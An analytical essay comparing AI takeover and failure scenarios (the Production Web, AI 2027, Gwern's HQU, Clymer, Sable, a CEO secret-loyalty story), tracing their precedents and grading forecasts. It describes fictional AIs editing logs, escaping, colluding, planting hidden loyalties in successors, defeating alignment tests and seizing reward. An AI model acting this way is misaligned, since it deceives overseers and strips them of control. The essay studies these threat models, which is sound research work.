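In the comments, Christiano asked why any firm would aim to maximize production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. An aligned firm would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as its rivals, but it would then use the proceeds for its owners, who need food and oxygen. If oxygen were running short, aligned AI managers should work as hard to secure it as they do to build factories. They could also warn their boards of what was coming, since it would be disastrous for the firms' own aims too.

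Christiano also doubted that a firm would lose much of its competitive position by looking after people. He estimated that if the average owner reinvests 99 per cent of their income and one owner reinvests only 95 per cent, that owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument. Either way, the owner would be thousands of times richer than before.

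Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, so he thought it unsafe to treat a nearly aligned system as perfectly aligned.

Critch also described how a board might lose control. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects the AI's course. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to manage with fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every firm's board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they can't reach an agreement. Critch called this a failure of bargaining and said he should have made it clearer in the stories.

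Christiano thought such an AI was plainly misaligned. It keeps its owner content from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the owner really wants, which he saw as a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. Another commenter suggested that the two men disagreed about how much effort the meetings would take. If a few people can do a check in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned and competition causes most of the harm. If a check takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the technical problem was serious from the start.

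Christiano saw the story as an alignment failure. He thought competition explained why firms hand over so much power, but that better technical work on each system would prevent the disaster. Critch thought it was a coordination failure, because competition would push boards to give up whatever control the engineers had provided. He wanted more new researchers to study cooperation and bargaining, since he expected companies to invest in alignment anyway. Christiano thought aligning individual systems was the easiest way to make progress.

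Shah, who summarized the story for a newsletter, thought it would stop being plausible if people fixed either of its two failures, and Critch agreed. In the two-firm example, either a fine or quicker checks would also be enough to prevent the failure.

Christiano has the better case about the story Critch published. In that story, the firms have opaque goals that nobody chose, and no scene shows a board deciding to give up its checks. The version in Critch's comments is better because it includes that decision and a reason for it. Christiano was in effect asking Critch to retell the story once more, with aligned AI, and when Critch tried, he had to explain a step he had left out.

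Even that version needs a reason for governments to do nothing. By Shulman's figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produce about 40 per cent of the world's output, and he thought AI and computing were even more concentrated. If these countries' leaders had honest AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to die. Shulman thought the countries had the power and the motive to force a slowdown, much as they have avoided nuclear war. He accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't.

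Critch gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction this century from two or more cultures racing to give up control of their technology, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power. In his account, one group within a country comes to care only about growth, its firms outperform everyone else's, and rival countries copy them to keep up. The growth-minded firms then cooperate with each other better than the countries do. Christiano asked for a concrete example, because an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose business. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but monopolies owned by people could make the same deal. Critch hasn't shown why indifference to human welfare would make firms better at cooperating.

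### Was the Production Web new?

Critch lists many forerunners. The general worry goes back at least to 2004, when Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* described futures in which competition keeps producing complex and intelligent organization while gradually eliminating what people value. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society full of economic miracles with nobody there to benefit, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Scott Alexander singled out the passage in his Slate Star Codex post *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014).

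A few weeks later, *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) described multipolar traps, in which people can get ahead by sacrificing something they value, so those who refuse fall behind. The essay uses Moloch, an ancient god, to represent the process that keeps a system going even when everyone hates it. Several of Critch's colleagues thought of the essay when he described the Production Web to them.

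The closest match to a story of failure among many AI systems is Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with software and robots, and each change makes business sense. Then a fund run by an algorithm buys the company, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated firms. Alexander imagines this happening everywhere, until the economy grows very fast but serves nobody.

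The essay also anticipates both sides of the argument between Critch and Christiano. Alexander doubts that people could drop out of the economy, because somebody has to invest in the first company, and every chain of ownership should lead back to a human. This is essentially Christiano's question. But Alexander also imagines a hundred layers of companies between a mine and its human customers, each slightly off from what the one below it wants. By the hundredth layer, the error could be very large, which is Critch's point about numbers slightly below one.

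Alexander suggests a way for such an economy to lose its human customers by accident. One company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. They could keep trading and expanding whether or not any person wanted steel or robots. He says he doesn't know whether a real economy could form such a loop.

Other writers had described how competition makes firms give up control. In 2015, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy argued that in fields such as corporate management and warfare, organizations whose opponents use AI may have little choice but to give their own systems more and more control. In Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac" (1955), automated factories keep producing and using up resources after people want them to stop. Critch had never read "Autofac" when he reinvented part of its plot 66 years later. He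 added a reference to it after a reader pointed out the resemblance.

The Production Web is a dramatization. Earlier writers had described competition pushing people out of decisions, firms that trade only with each other, and an economy that no longer serves human needs, and Alexander had already combined most of these ideas. The difficulty of proving harm in court is a good detail, but the disaster doesn't depend on it, because in the third version governments fail for other reasons. The war story is also a dramatization. *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the film loosely based on *Red Alert*, already had a machine that retaliates automatically and kills everyone.

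Critch claimed that the kind of research he was asking for was important and neglected, but not that it was new. His main contribution is the method of retelling, which lets writers check whether a proposed remedy stops a disaster or only changes who carries it out.

### Rival AI systems in the January 2026 scenario

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) also retells an earlier story, *AI 2027*, with two main changes. The leading American company, OpenBrain, now has two strong rivals only a month behind. OpenBrain's misaligned system, Agent-4, now fights back when people decide to shut it down, whereas in the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* it gives up.

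In the new scenario, one rival, NeuroMorph, sells an AI system that a hospital network uses to update the software in its drug dispensers. The system removes a safety check to make the code faster, although it has identified that this could cause overdoses, and four intensive care patients die. The deaths lead to protests and more government oversight. The other rival, Elaris, uses NeuroMorph's safety research and produces Elara-3, which is mostly aligned.

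Agent-4 expects its developers to discover that it is misaligned, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. China's leading system is also misaligned, and the two combine their operations so closely that betrayal would be too damaging for either. Meanwhile, the American president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other's alignment. Agent-4 has edited its logs, and human experts find the results ambiguous, but the president shuts Agent-4 down anyway.

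By then, copies of Agent-4 have escaped. Agent-4 publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that any government with enough computing power can run it. Then it writes to the leaders of dozens of countries, claiming that the United States shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance. It offers to help them catch up, and more than a dozen governments start using it. It also secretly helps criminals and terrorists, which gives governments another reason to want its help with policing.

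Tensions rise until Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre. The misaligned systems estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of a takeover, so they offer Elara-3 a deal: they will leave Earth alone and take three-quarters of the rest of the universe. The White House accepts. The AI systems design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce both the secret deal and a public arms control treaty.

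This scenario involves many states and AI systems, but it is closer to a takeover story than to Critch's Production Web, because aligning one system, Agent-4, would prevent most of what happens. The Production Web would keep running even if one company's software were aligned.

Kokotajlo, an experienced scenario writer, wrote that before reading the scenario he hadn't carefully considered what two misaligned AI systems would do if one received a stolen copy of the other. But the general danger of AI systems colluding was already familiar. In 2022, for example, Eric Drexler had written about how to use several very capable AI systems without letting them collude.

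Agent-4's approach to weaker countries is more interesting, although part of it also has a precedent. In 2020, Kokotajlo pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires with the help of the empires' local enemies, as models for an AI takeover. The scenario adds that the shutdown itself helps Agent-4 find allies. When the most powerful country tests a system, declares it dangerous and keeps a rival system for itself, other governments have reason to doubt the verdict. Washington offers to share 15 per cent of its AI computing power only after Agent-4 has made its own offer, and many governments think they would still depend on the United States.

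One remedy would be to let other countries join the tests before anyone has to shut a system down. That wouldn't have helped the Aztecs, and better alignment testing by the United States alone might not help either. This part of the scenario seems to be a new combination, in which one country's justified safety decision leads others to adopt the system it rejected. The idea may already appear in the literature on arms control, where states have long suspected each other's inspections.

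Competition also has some good effects in this scenario. Companies release powerful systems earlier to raise money, so the public sees the danger sooner. Having more companies also raises the chance that at least one will build an aligned system. These effects don't count against Critch, because the scenario doesn't test his mechanism. Its author gave little weight to the pressure to neglect safety, because OpenBrain already spends only 3 per cent of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027*. He also made alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent, so readers can't tell how much of the better outcome comes from having more companies.

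In the LessWrong discussion of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a reader asked at what point AI systems, rather than the companies that own them, start to control resources. Another answered that this happens once the AI systems have enough military power to stop others from taking the resources. This explains how the owners lose control more clearly than the Production Web does. But it depends mostly on governments letting Agent-4 aim their missiles and drones, and Kokotajlo thought the political upheaval felt a bit too fast. He still took it seriously because similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises.

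The author was surprised that his ending closely resembled the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He couldn't tell whether the similarity reflected something real or his own lack of imagination, and he admits he took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. One way to find out would be to give the first half of the scenario to writers who have never read *AI 2027* and see how they end it.

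## Takeover stories and AI 2027

The January 2026 scenario took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, probably the best-known story of AI takeover. Kokotajlo and his colleagues followed the most likely branch at each step, so *AI 2027* is a hard test of the idea that working out the details reveals new threats.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. China steals one of them, Agent-2, for its own leading company, DeepCent. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do most of OpenBrain's research, and the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Someone leaks the team's memo, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the trust of the government and the armed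 forces and makes a deal with China's AI. In 2030 the two systems' joint successor kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build safer systems, which leaves the committee in charge of superintelligence.

### AI that improves AI

In early 2026, Agent-1 lets OpenBrain make as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. AI 2027 calls this a progress multiplier of 1.5. It covers only progress from better methods, which is about half of all AI progress. The rest comes from growing computing power. The multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September, because each generation of models helps design the next.

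In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed, yet its methods improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. This is because progress also depends on choosing good experiments and having the computers and time to run them.

The British mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and called it the last invention people would ever need to make. The physicist Max Tegmark borrowed the phrase for *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), a story about a team inside a company that builds such a machine while most of their colleagues think success is decades away. The bottlenecks in *AI 2027* affect how fast the loop runs but don't add a causal step, so this part of the story dramatizes Good's argument.

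### An AI that designs its own successor

Agent-4 gets its goals from training that mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. OpenBrain can check honesty only on questions with clear answers, so on other questions the training rewards claims that look honest, whether or not they are. Agent-4 comes to treat OpenBrain's rules much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* gave a similar account of the model Alex in 2022.

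In AI 2027, Agent-4 plans to make its successor, Agent-5, serve Agent-4 instead of the company, OpenBrain. It doesn't try to escape, since OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5 as long as it looks trustworthy. It can do most of this work openly, because research on giving Agent-5 one set of goals looks much like research on giving it another. When people ask about the results, Agent-4 makes its explanations needlessly confusing, because clear ones might help them align Agent-4 itself.

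Agent-4 has its own alignment problem. Its goals are a jumble of drives, and it isn't sure which of them it would want to pass on. It therefore gives Agent-5 a single aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system able to improve itself would try to keep its goals intact through every change. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a closer precedent from ordinary software in 1984. He explained how someone could tamper with a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software. The altered compiler would plant a hidden flaw in other programs and pass the alteration on to every new compiler built with it. Anyone who read the new compiler's source code would find nothing wrong.

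One defence is to compile the new compiler again with an independent compiler and compare the results. OpenBrain's safety team similarly proposes setting Agent-4 aside and having Agent-3 design the next system. The defence works less well for AI, because the older system may be too weak and there is no exact copy to compare against. Still, an independent builder would stop the flaw from being passed on in both cases, so the two count as the same mechanism.

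Sabotaged research also appeared earlier, in Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023). In it, AI systems use faked data to promote new algorithms, and people use the algorithms for a while before strange behaviour makes them investigate. One commenter thought companies could more easily avoid such failures with fixed limits on what a system may output. Such limits might stop a system from giving out a dangerous recipe, but they can't detect a false research result.

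### The vote

The evidence against Agent-4 is suggestive. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity detect thoughts about deception and takeover even when its work doesn't call for them. But AI systems often behave oddly, and the probes have raised false alarms before.

Some of the researchers want to stop using Agent-4 until they understand what is going on. Their opponents answer that DeepCent is only two months behind and could be stopped only by an attack on its data centres or a last-minute treaty. After the vote to continue, OpenBrain adjusts its rules and does some retraining. The warning signs disappear, and the leaders are easily persuaded that the problem has gone too.

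Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race in 2013, in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team can go faster by being less careful. More teams, more hostility between them, or better information about everyone's progress can increase the danger. The vote dramatizes this idea, because OpenBrain's leaders know almost exactly how far behind DeepCent is, and that knowledge is the main argument for continuing. The vote also dramatizes Cotra's earlier warning that punishing a model for suspicious behaviour may only teach it to wait.

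The slowdown ending suggests that the pressure to race is weaker than it first appears. The committee has the same rival and the same evidence, but two of its ten members vote the other way. The team attributes this to public pressure and fear of misalignment, although both are also present in the race ending. The race therefore makes the catastrophe more likely but not inevitable, and the story meets Carpenter and colleagues' requirement that a different human choice would have prevented it.

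### The deal between rivals

By early 2028, China's DeepCent-2 has worked out what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two systems have different goals but agree to support each other against the humans. Each then convinces its own country's armed forces that the other side is building terrifying weapons. In 2029 the two countries make peace by replacing both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which serves the two AI systems even though people believe it will serve both nations.

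The deal in *AI 2027* dramatizes older ideas. D. F. Jones used the central one in his novel *Colossus* (1966), in which the United States and the Soviet Union each put a computer in charge of its nuclear missiles. The two computers demand a direct link, begin to act as one, and use the missiles to make people obey. Wei Dai discussed the more technical part in 2019, when he suggested that AI systems might coordinate more easily than people by merging into one agent that pursues a combination of their goals.

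*AI 2027 response*, a criticism of this part of the plot, questions whether the merger would work. A model's values may be too hard to separate from the rest of it for anyone to extract them and put them into a new system in a reasonable time. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 might then prefer to fight, or to agree to let chance decide which of them is eliminated.

The objection matters less to people's chances than it seems to. According to *AI 2027*, December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control, more than a year before the peace deal. Without the deal, humans would still have lost control, but the two systems might go to war, and people might die in that war instead of from the biological weapons that Consensus-1 releases.

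In the slowdown ending, the deal has more effect. America's Safer-4 is aligned, but China's DeepCent-2 is not. The Americans offer to prove this to China, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick and decline to hand over their model. They agree to run tests themselves and find nothing wrong, perhaps because DeepCent-2 controls the security of the computers used. DeepCent-2 then secretly betrays China in return for a share of the resources in space, and in 2030 the AI systems help to bring down the Chinese government. This version depends on China being unable to believe a rival's true warning about China's own AI.

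### Who commands an obedient AI

The slowdown ending also has a danger that doesn't depend on misalignment. OpenBrain needs more computing power to make up for the time it lost. The president uses emergency powers to shut down the projects of its five main American competitors and transfer most of their computers to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. The rival executives get seats on the committee that decides whose orders the AI systems follow. The committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president.

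Some members fantasize about taking over the world. They could give the AI systems a secret loyalty, so that the systems appear to serve everyone while working for a few people. Nobody tries it, partly because the conspirators might betray each other. The safer models also reason in readable English, so researchers who can spot hidden misalignment could spot hidden loyalty too.

The committee then behaves fairly well. It gives both presidential candidates equal access to AI advice, partly on principle and partly for fear that someone would expose favoritism. But it also releases a superhuman model with instructions to improve the public's opinion of AI, without telling the public. Later, people have an AI adviser on their phones that tries to answer honestly, except on certain topics. Readers who are relieved that humans stayed in control may not notice that only a few people hold that control.

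This part of *AI 2027* also dramatizes an earlier idea, which the scenario cites. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis predicted that power over nature would end up as the power of a few people, whom he called the Conditioners, to shape everyone who came after them. A footnote to *AI 2027* identifies the Conditioners as Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart in the race ending, and as the committee in the slowdown ending. *AI 2027* also quotes an old email in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned Elon Musk and Sam Altman against a company structure that could let one of them become a dictator.

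### What the combination adds

The five mechanisms affect one another, and much of the story's force comes from how quickly they do so. When AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, a two-month lead equals three months of ordinary algorithmic progress. At 50 times, the same two-month lead would equal more than eight years of progress if the pace held. Coming second is then far more frightening, so it is harder for a company to spend a month investigating an odd test result.

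Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had already connected these ideas in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated research to make progress extremely fast, and he wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead over China, partly so that it could give up some of that lead for safety.

AI 2027 also describes how a successor model affects the evidence people can get. While Agent-4 is OpenBrain's best system, the researchers can still test it, compare its answers and shut it down. Once Agent-5 is running, it designs most of the monitoring system and keeps worrying results from the committee. OpenBrain leaves much of the checking to Agent-2, because it can't justify paying more to run a slower and less capable model. By the end of 2027, people could probably still switch Agent-5 off, but they can no longer find out that they should.

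OpenBrain therefore has to decide what to do about Agent-4 before Agent-5 arrives, which is well before any AI system could win a fight. Faster research brings that date closer and means that each month of delay gives up more progress. One remedy would be to forbid a system under suspicion from working on its successor or on the tools that monitor it. A longer lead wouldn't be enough if OpenBrain let Agent-4 do both during the extra months.

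This tentative combination seems new, although people had discussed the risks of using AI to align more powerful AI for years, and somebody may have already made the same point about deadlines. The slowdown ending also breaks the proposed rule. According to a footnote, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train its safer replacement because research now moves too fast for humans to do it unaided. The researchers believe they can keep Agent-4 under control. A writer could start a third ending from that point.

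The team reports that its research and games forced it to be much more concrete than people usually are and gave it a better sense of the strategic situation. The results fit that description. AI 2027 is useful mainly for showing the order and speed of events, which helps a reader see which decision comes too late.

### A model that takes itself for the villain

AI 2027 explains in a footnote that takeover stories often have the AI break out of its data centre, but that Agent-4 has little reason to take the risk. It admits this could be wrong, since an escaped copy could act without waiting for human approval, and a company in a race might respond badly even if it noticed the escape.

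*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern, 2022) is a story about an AI that escapes. A researcher starts a routine experiment and goes out to bars. The run is small enough to avoid a legal reporting requirement, so nobody else looks at it. The program, HQU, improves until it understands that it is a system in training and that its reward is only another piece of software. Then it reads an old web page about Clippy, a fictional AI that behaves well at first and later takes over the world to make paperclips.

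HQU is trained to predict text, so it constantly infers who might be speaking and what their situation is. Clippy's situation closely resembles its own, and HQU assigns a probability of about 0.001 per cent to being Clippy. It predicts that Clippy would seize the computers that set its reward. The predicted reward is enormous, so HQU begins to favour the actions Clippy would take. It then treats those actions as further evidence that it is Clippy.

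To illustrate the loop with an invented number, suppose Clippy would take a certain kind of action five times as often as a harmless system. Each time HQU takes such an action, it multiplies its estimate of the odds that it is Clippy by five. After three actions the probability has risen from one in 100,000 to about one in 800, and after eight it is roughly 80 per cent.

HQU's reasoning is mistaken. A harmless system that had read the same page would drift towards the same actions, so the drift is not good evidence of anything. The size of the reward also depends only on whether the plan would work, not on HQU's identity. But a model that learned its habits of reasoning from prediction might make such mistakes, and acting on them would still be dangerous.

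Without the web page about Clippy, HQU might still discover that it could gain by seizing control of its reward. This is an older danger, in which a system tampers with its reward instead of earning it. Protecting the reward would address that danger, but the danger that a system learns from stories of rogue AI needs a different remedy, which might be to remove those stories from the training data. The company in the story does censor its data, but its secret list of sensitive terms doesn't include "paperclip".

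Of the mechanisms in these takeover stories, the role-playing loop seems the most likely to be new. The sociologist Robert Merton described self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, and in 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a prediction machine whose forecasts help to bring about what they predict. Neither describes a system that infers from fiction what kind of thing it is and then confirms the inference by acting on it. This conclusion is provisional because online discussions of language models from before 2022 might contain an earlier version.

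*AI 2027* also gives the idea some support. It describes a newly trained language model as a simulator of authors that can take on whatever character the text suggests, and offers this as an explanation for why science fiction tropes appear in the behaviour of real systems. Researchers have since run experiments on models trained on stories about AI.

After HQU escapes, it doesn't know whether anyone has noticed. If someone has, it could lose its only copy by hiding, so it quickly steals money and rents as many computers as it can. Agent-4, by contrast, can be patient because people trust it. Whether an AI system acts suddenly or slowly may thus depend on how secure it thinks its position is.

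### War and plague

In late 2025, the two highest-rated items in the story collection on LessWrong were Gwern's story and Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025). Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published his story in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027*, and the early events of the two are very similar. In both, a company automates its research, its best model begins to reason in a form that people can't read, and the model gradually takes control of the systems that are supposed to check it.

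Then the model prepares for open conflict. It gets copies of itself into other countries and provokes a war between the United States and China, which keeps the two most powerful governments from acting together against it. It also releases engineered diseases, and a small number of people survive under its care.

Clymer and the *AI 2027* team drew on the same older ideas at about the same time, so the first part doesn't need a separate verdict. The war has a famous precedent in the film *Terminator 2* (1991), in which the military AI Skynet fires missiles at Russia because the counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. Clymer's version is a subtler dramatization that relies on deception, but a dependable line of communication between the two governments would help against either.

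Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell another takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic gives its new model, Sable, enormous computing power for one night to work on famous math problems. Sable realizes that its goals conflict with the company's, gets copies of itself out of the company, and starts earning money and recruiting people over the internet.

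Sable still needs people to run the power stations and factories, so it can't simply kill everyone. It makes people depend on it by releasing a virus that causes cancer in many of those who catch it. People give AI systems more computers in the hope of finding treatments, and robots replace workers who have died or are too ill to work.

None of the AI stories already discussed has a close match for that step. But without it, Sable could wait for people to automate their economy voluntarily, as they do in *AI 2027*, and the story would reach the same ending more slowly. The step therefore belongs to the plot. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably agree, since they compare humanity to a person playing chess against a far stronger program. An observer can be confident that the program will win without being able to predict the moves.

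The Sable story therefore illustrates an argument they already held. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky had described a superintelligence that starts with only an internet connection, gets people to do physical work for it without understanding the purpose, and uses biology to build its own tools. The manufactured emergency is still worth remembering for settings with a weaker AI, where it might decide whether the AI succeeds.

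### The chief executive's secret

The last story, Kastner's (2025) *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, has no misaligned AI. The AI Futures Project published it on 21 October 2025. It uses the same companies and dates as *AI 2027*, but OpenBrain's engineers know how to give AI systems the goals they choose. They are much worse at checking which goals a system has. Kastner acknowledges some tension between these assumptions, because a company that can't check an AI system's goals will find it hard to know whether the training worked.

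In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive worries that the government will push him aside. He asks an unmonitored version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request whether it could make the company's future systems secretly loyal to him. He then persuades a few compliant employees that he is investigating spies and needs some of the safeguards lifted. By the time Agent-4 is ready, it appears to follow OpenBrain's published rules but really serves him.

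The government sets up its oversight committee soon afterwards and takes away his special powers, but this comes too late because he still controls the company's AI. Agent-4 makes its successor, Agent-5, loyal to him too. When rival executives demand to inspect Agent-5, it defeats their tests, and their suspicions look like envy. Agent-5 then improves his public image and quietly damages his opponents. He ends up like a shogun, a military ruler who governed Japan while the emperor kept the title.

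In mid-April 2025, before the story appeared, the research organization Forethought published a report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The report discussed secret loyalties and exclusive access to powerful AI, the two things the chief executive relies on in the story. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it drew heavily on the report, and thanks all three for their comments.

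It is less clear who first had the idea of secret loyalty itself. *AI 2027* has a passage on executives who consider giving AI systems hidden loyalties, and it came out on 3 April, about two weeks before Forethought's report. That gap is too short to show who thought of the idea first, and the passage describes the general possibility as something people had discussed privately for at least ten years. Thompson's compiler already had a hidden loyalty that one version passes on to the next, and Tegmark had already imagined a small team taking over the world with an AI that obeyed it. The story dramatizes an argument that was six months old, with parts that were much older.

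The story makes the order of events clear. A government that takes over an AI company after the loyalties are in place may only appear to control it. The AI Futures Project thinks an alert government could prevent this much more easily than misalignment. It recommends monitoring everyone at these companies, including the chief executive, and not giving anyone an AI system that complies with every request. It also recommends that no single person or AI system understand all of the safeguards.

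In the LessWrong discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one commenter guessed that subtle manipulation would multiply the CEO's odds of becoming a dictator by ten at most, and that those odds were so low to begin with that he would probably still fail. This is a good objection to the CEO's quiet rise, but a weaker one to the underlying threat, because Agent-5 has also left hidden weaknesses in the army's autonomous weapons, and he could probably use those to seize power openly.

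Members of the project estimate a 2 to 20 per cent chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator, assuming people avoid an AI takeover. An outsider couldn't tell this plot from one in which the AI is using the chief executive and will discard him later, and the chief executive would have trouble too.

| Story | Mechanism | Earliest prior statement found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI speeds up the research that improves AI | Good, 1965 | Dramatization |
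| *AI 2027* | A system gives its successor a hidden loyalty | Thompson, 1984, for compilers; Omohundro, 2008, for AI keeping its goals | Dramatization |
| *AI 2027* | Fear of losing a race outweighs warning signs | Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 | Dramatization |
| *AI 2027* | Rival AI systems join forces against their owners | Jones, *Colossus*, 1966 | Dramatization |
| *AI 2027* | A few people control what everyone else's future depends on | Lewis, 1943 | Dramatization |
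| *AI 2027* | A suspect system's successor arrives and hides the evidence before people can afford to investigate | Separate parts only, including Aschenbrenner, 2024, on speed and the value of a lead | New combination (tentative) |
| Gwern | A model reads about a rogue AI, suspects it is that AI, and treats its own actions as proof | None found; Merton, 1948, and Demski, 2019, are related | New mechanism (tentative) |
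| Clymer | A hidden AI sets governments against each other | *Terminator 2*, 1991 | Dramatization |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (Sable) | An escaped superintelligence uses people and biology until it no longer needs people | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Dramatization |
| Kastner | A company's head makes its AI secretly loyal before the government takes control | Forethought, April 2025; Thompson, 1984, for the inherited loyalty | Dramatization |

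## How the stories compare with events

A reader can check whether a failure story got its dates and quantities right, and whether the mechanism it described later appeared. Forecasters have scored dates and quantities several times and published the results. Checking the mechanism is a better test of whether the story identified a real threat, but it takes far more judgement.

### The 2021 forecast

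*What 2026 looks like* has the longest track record. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed its publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. The *AI 2027* team lists four developments that Kokotajlo correctly predicted more than a year before ChatGPT: models that reason step by step, the use of more computing power on each answer, sweeping controls on chip exports, and $100 million training runs.

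These are friendly reviews, since Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and the team cites the older forecast as a reason to trust the new one. Kokotajlo is more modest, and told jasmi.news that he got a bunch of things wrong and that dozens of other people could have been just as accurate.

None of the four successes is a way AI could cause a catastrophe. The story's passage on chatbots' feelings comes closest to a threat model, but he missed the training-data loop that would have made it one.

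### How the team graded AI 2027

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its story *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress at roughly 65 per cent of the story's pace.

To get this figure, the team gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading company in the story is worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April, and $500 billion by October. The rise took about two months in the story and about six in reality, so a simple calculation gives a pace of one third.

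The team then averages by category, such as revenue or computing power, which gives between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. For example, if seven computing power predictions were exactly on pace and three others, each in its own category, ran at half pace, the average would be 85 per cent across predictions but 62.5 per cent across categories. The team prefers categories because it is less sure what computing power will achieve than how much of it companies will buy, which is a sensible reason, but the headline figure depends on this choice of method.

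Some of the individual scores depend on similar choices, such as which forecast to compare progress with. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the programming tasks they can complete by the time a skilled person would need. By this measure, progress was slightly ahead of a typical forecast from the team's April 2025 model, but a third slower than the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

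OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the prediction of $18 billion. The team expected the best score on a standard programming test to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. The prediction of how much AI would speed up research also scored poorly, partly because a trial by METR led the team to conclude that it had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. In a reply to a reader, a member of the AI Futures Project said this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

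The team judged most of its predictions without numbers to be on schedule, though these leave more room for argument than the numerical ones. It had predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as Sydney's, but that year an xAI chatbot called itself MechaHitler. The graders called this a potential counterexample, but they had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke, and they weren't sure how much users were to blame.

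*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside reader's review, found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. The reviewer admitted that these were the easiest to verify.

In August 2026 the team graded the scenario again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. The new grading dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the bad miss on programming, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, so the increase doesn't simply mean that AI sped up. The update also admits several misses, including that China had apparently not brought its AI projects together in a national effort, as it does in the story's section for mid-2026, and that a survey the team used to track public concern about AI had shown no rise.

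By November the *AI 2027* scenario looked too slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4 per cent. METR's estimate is rough, because METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

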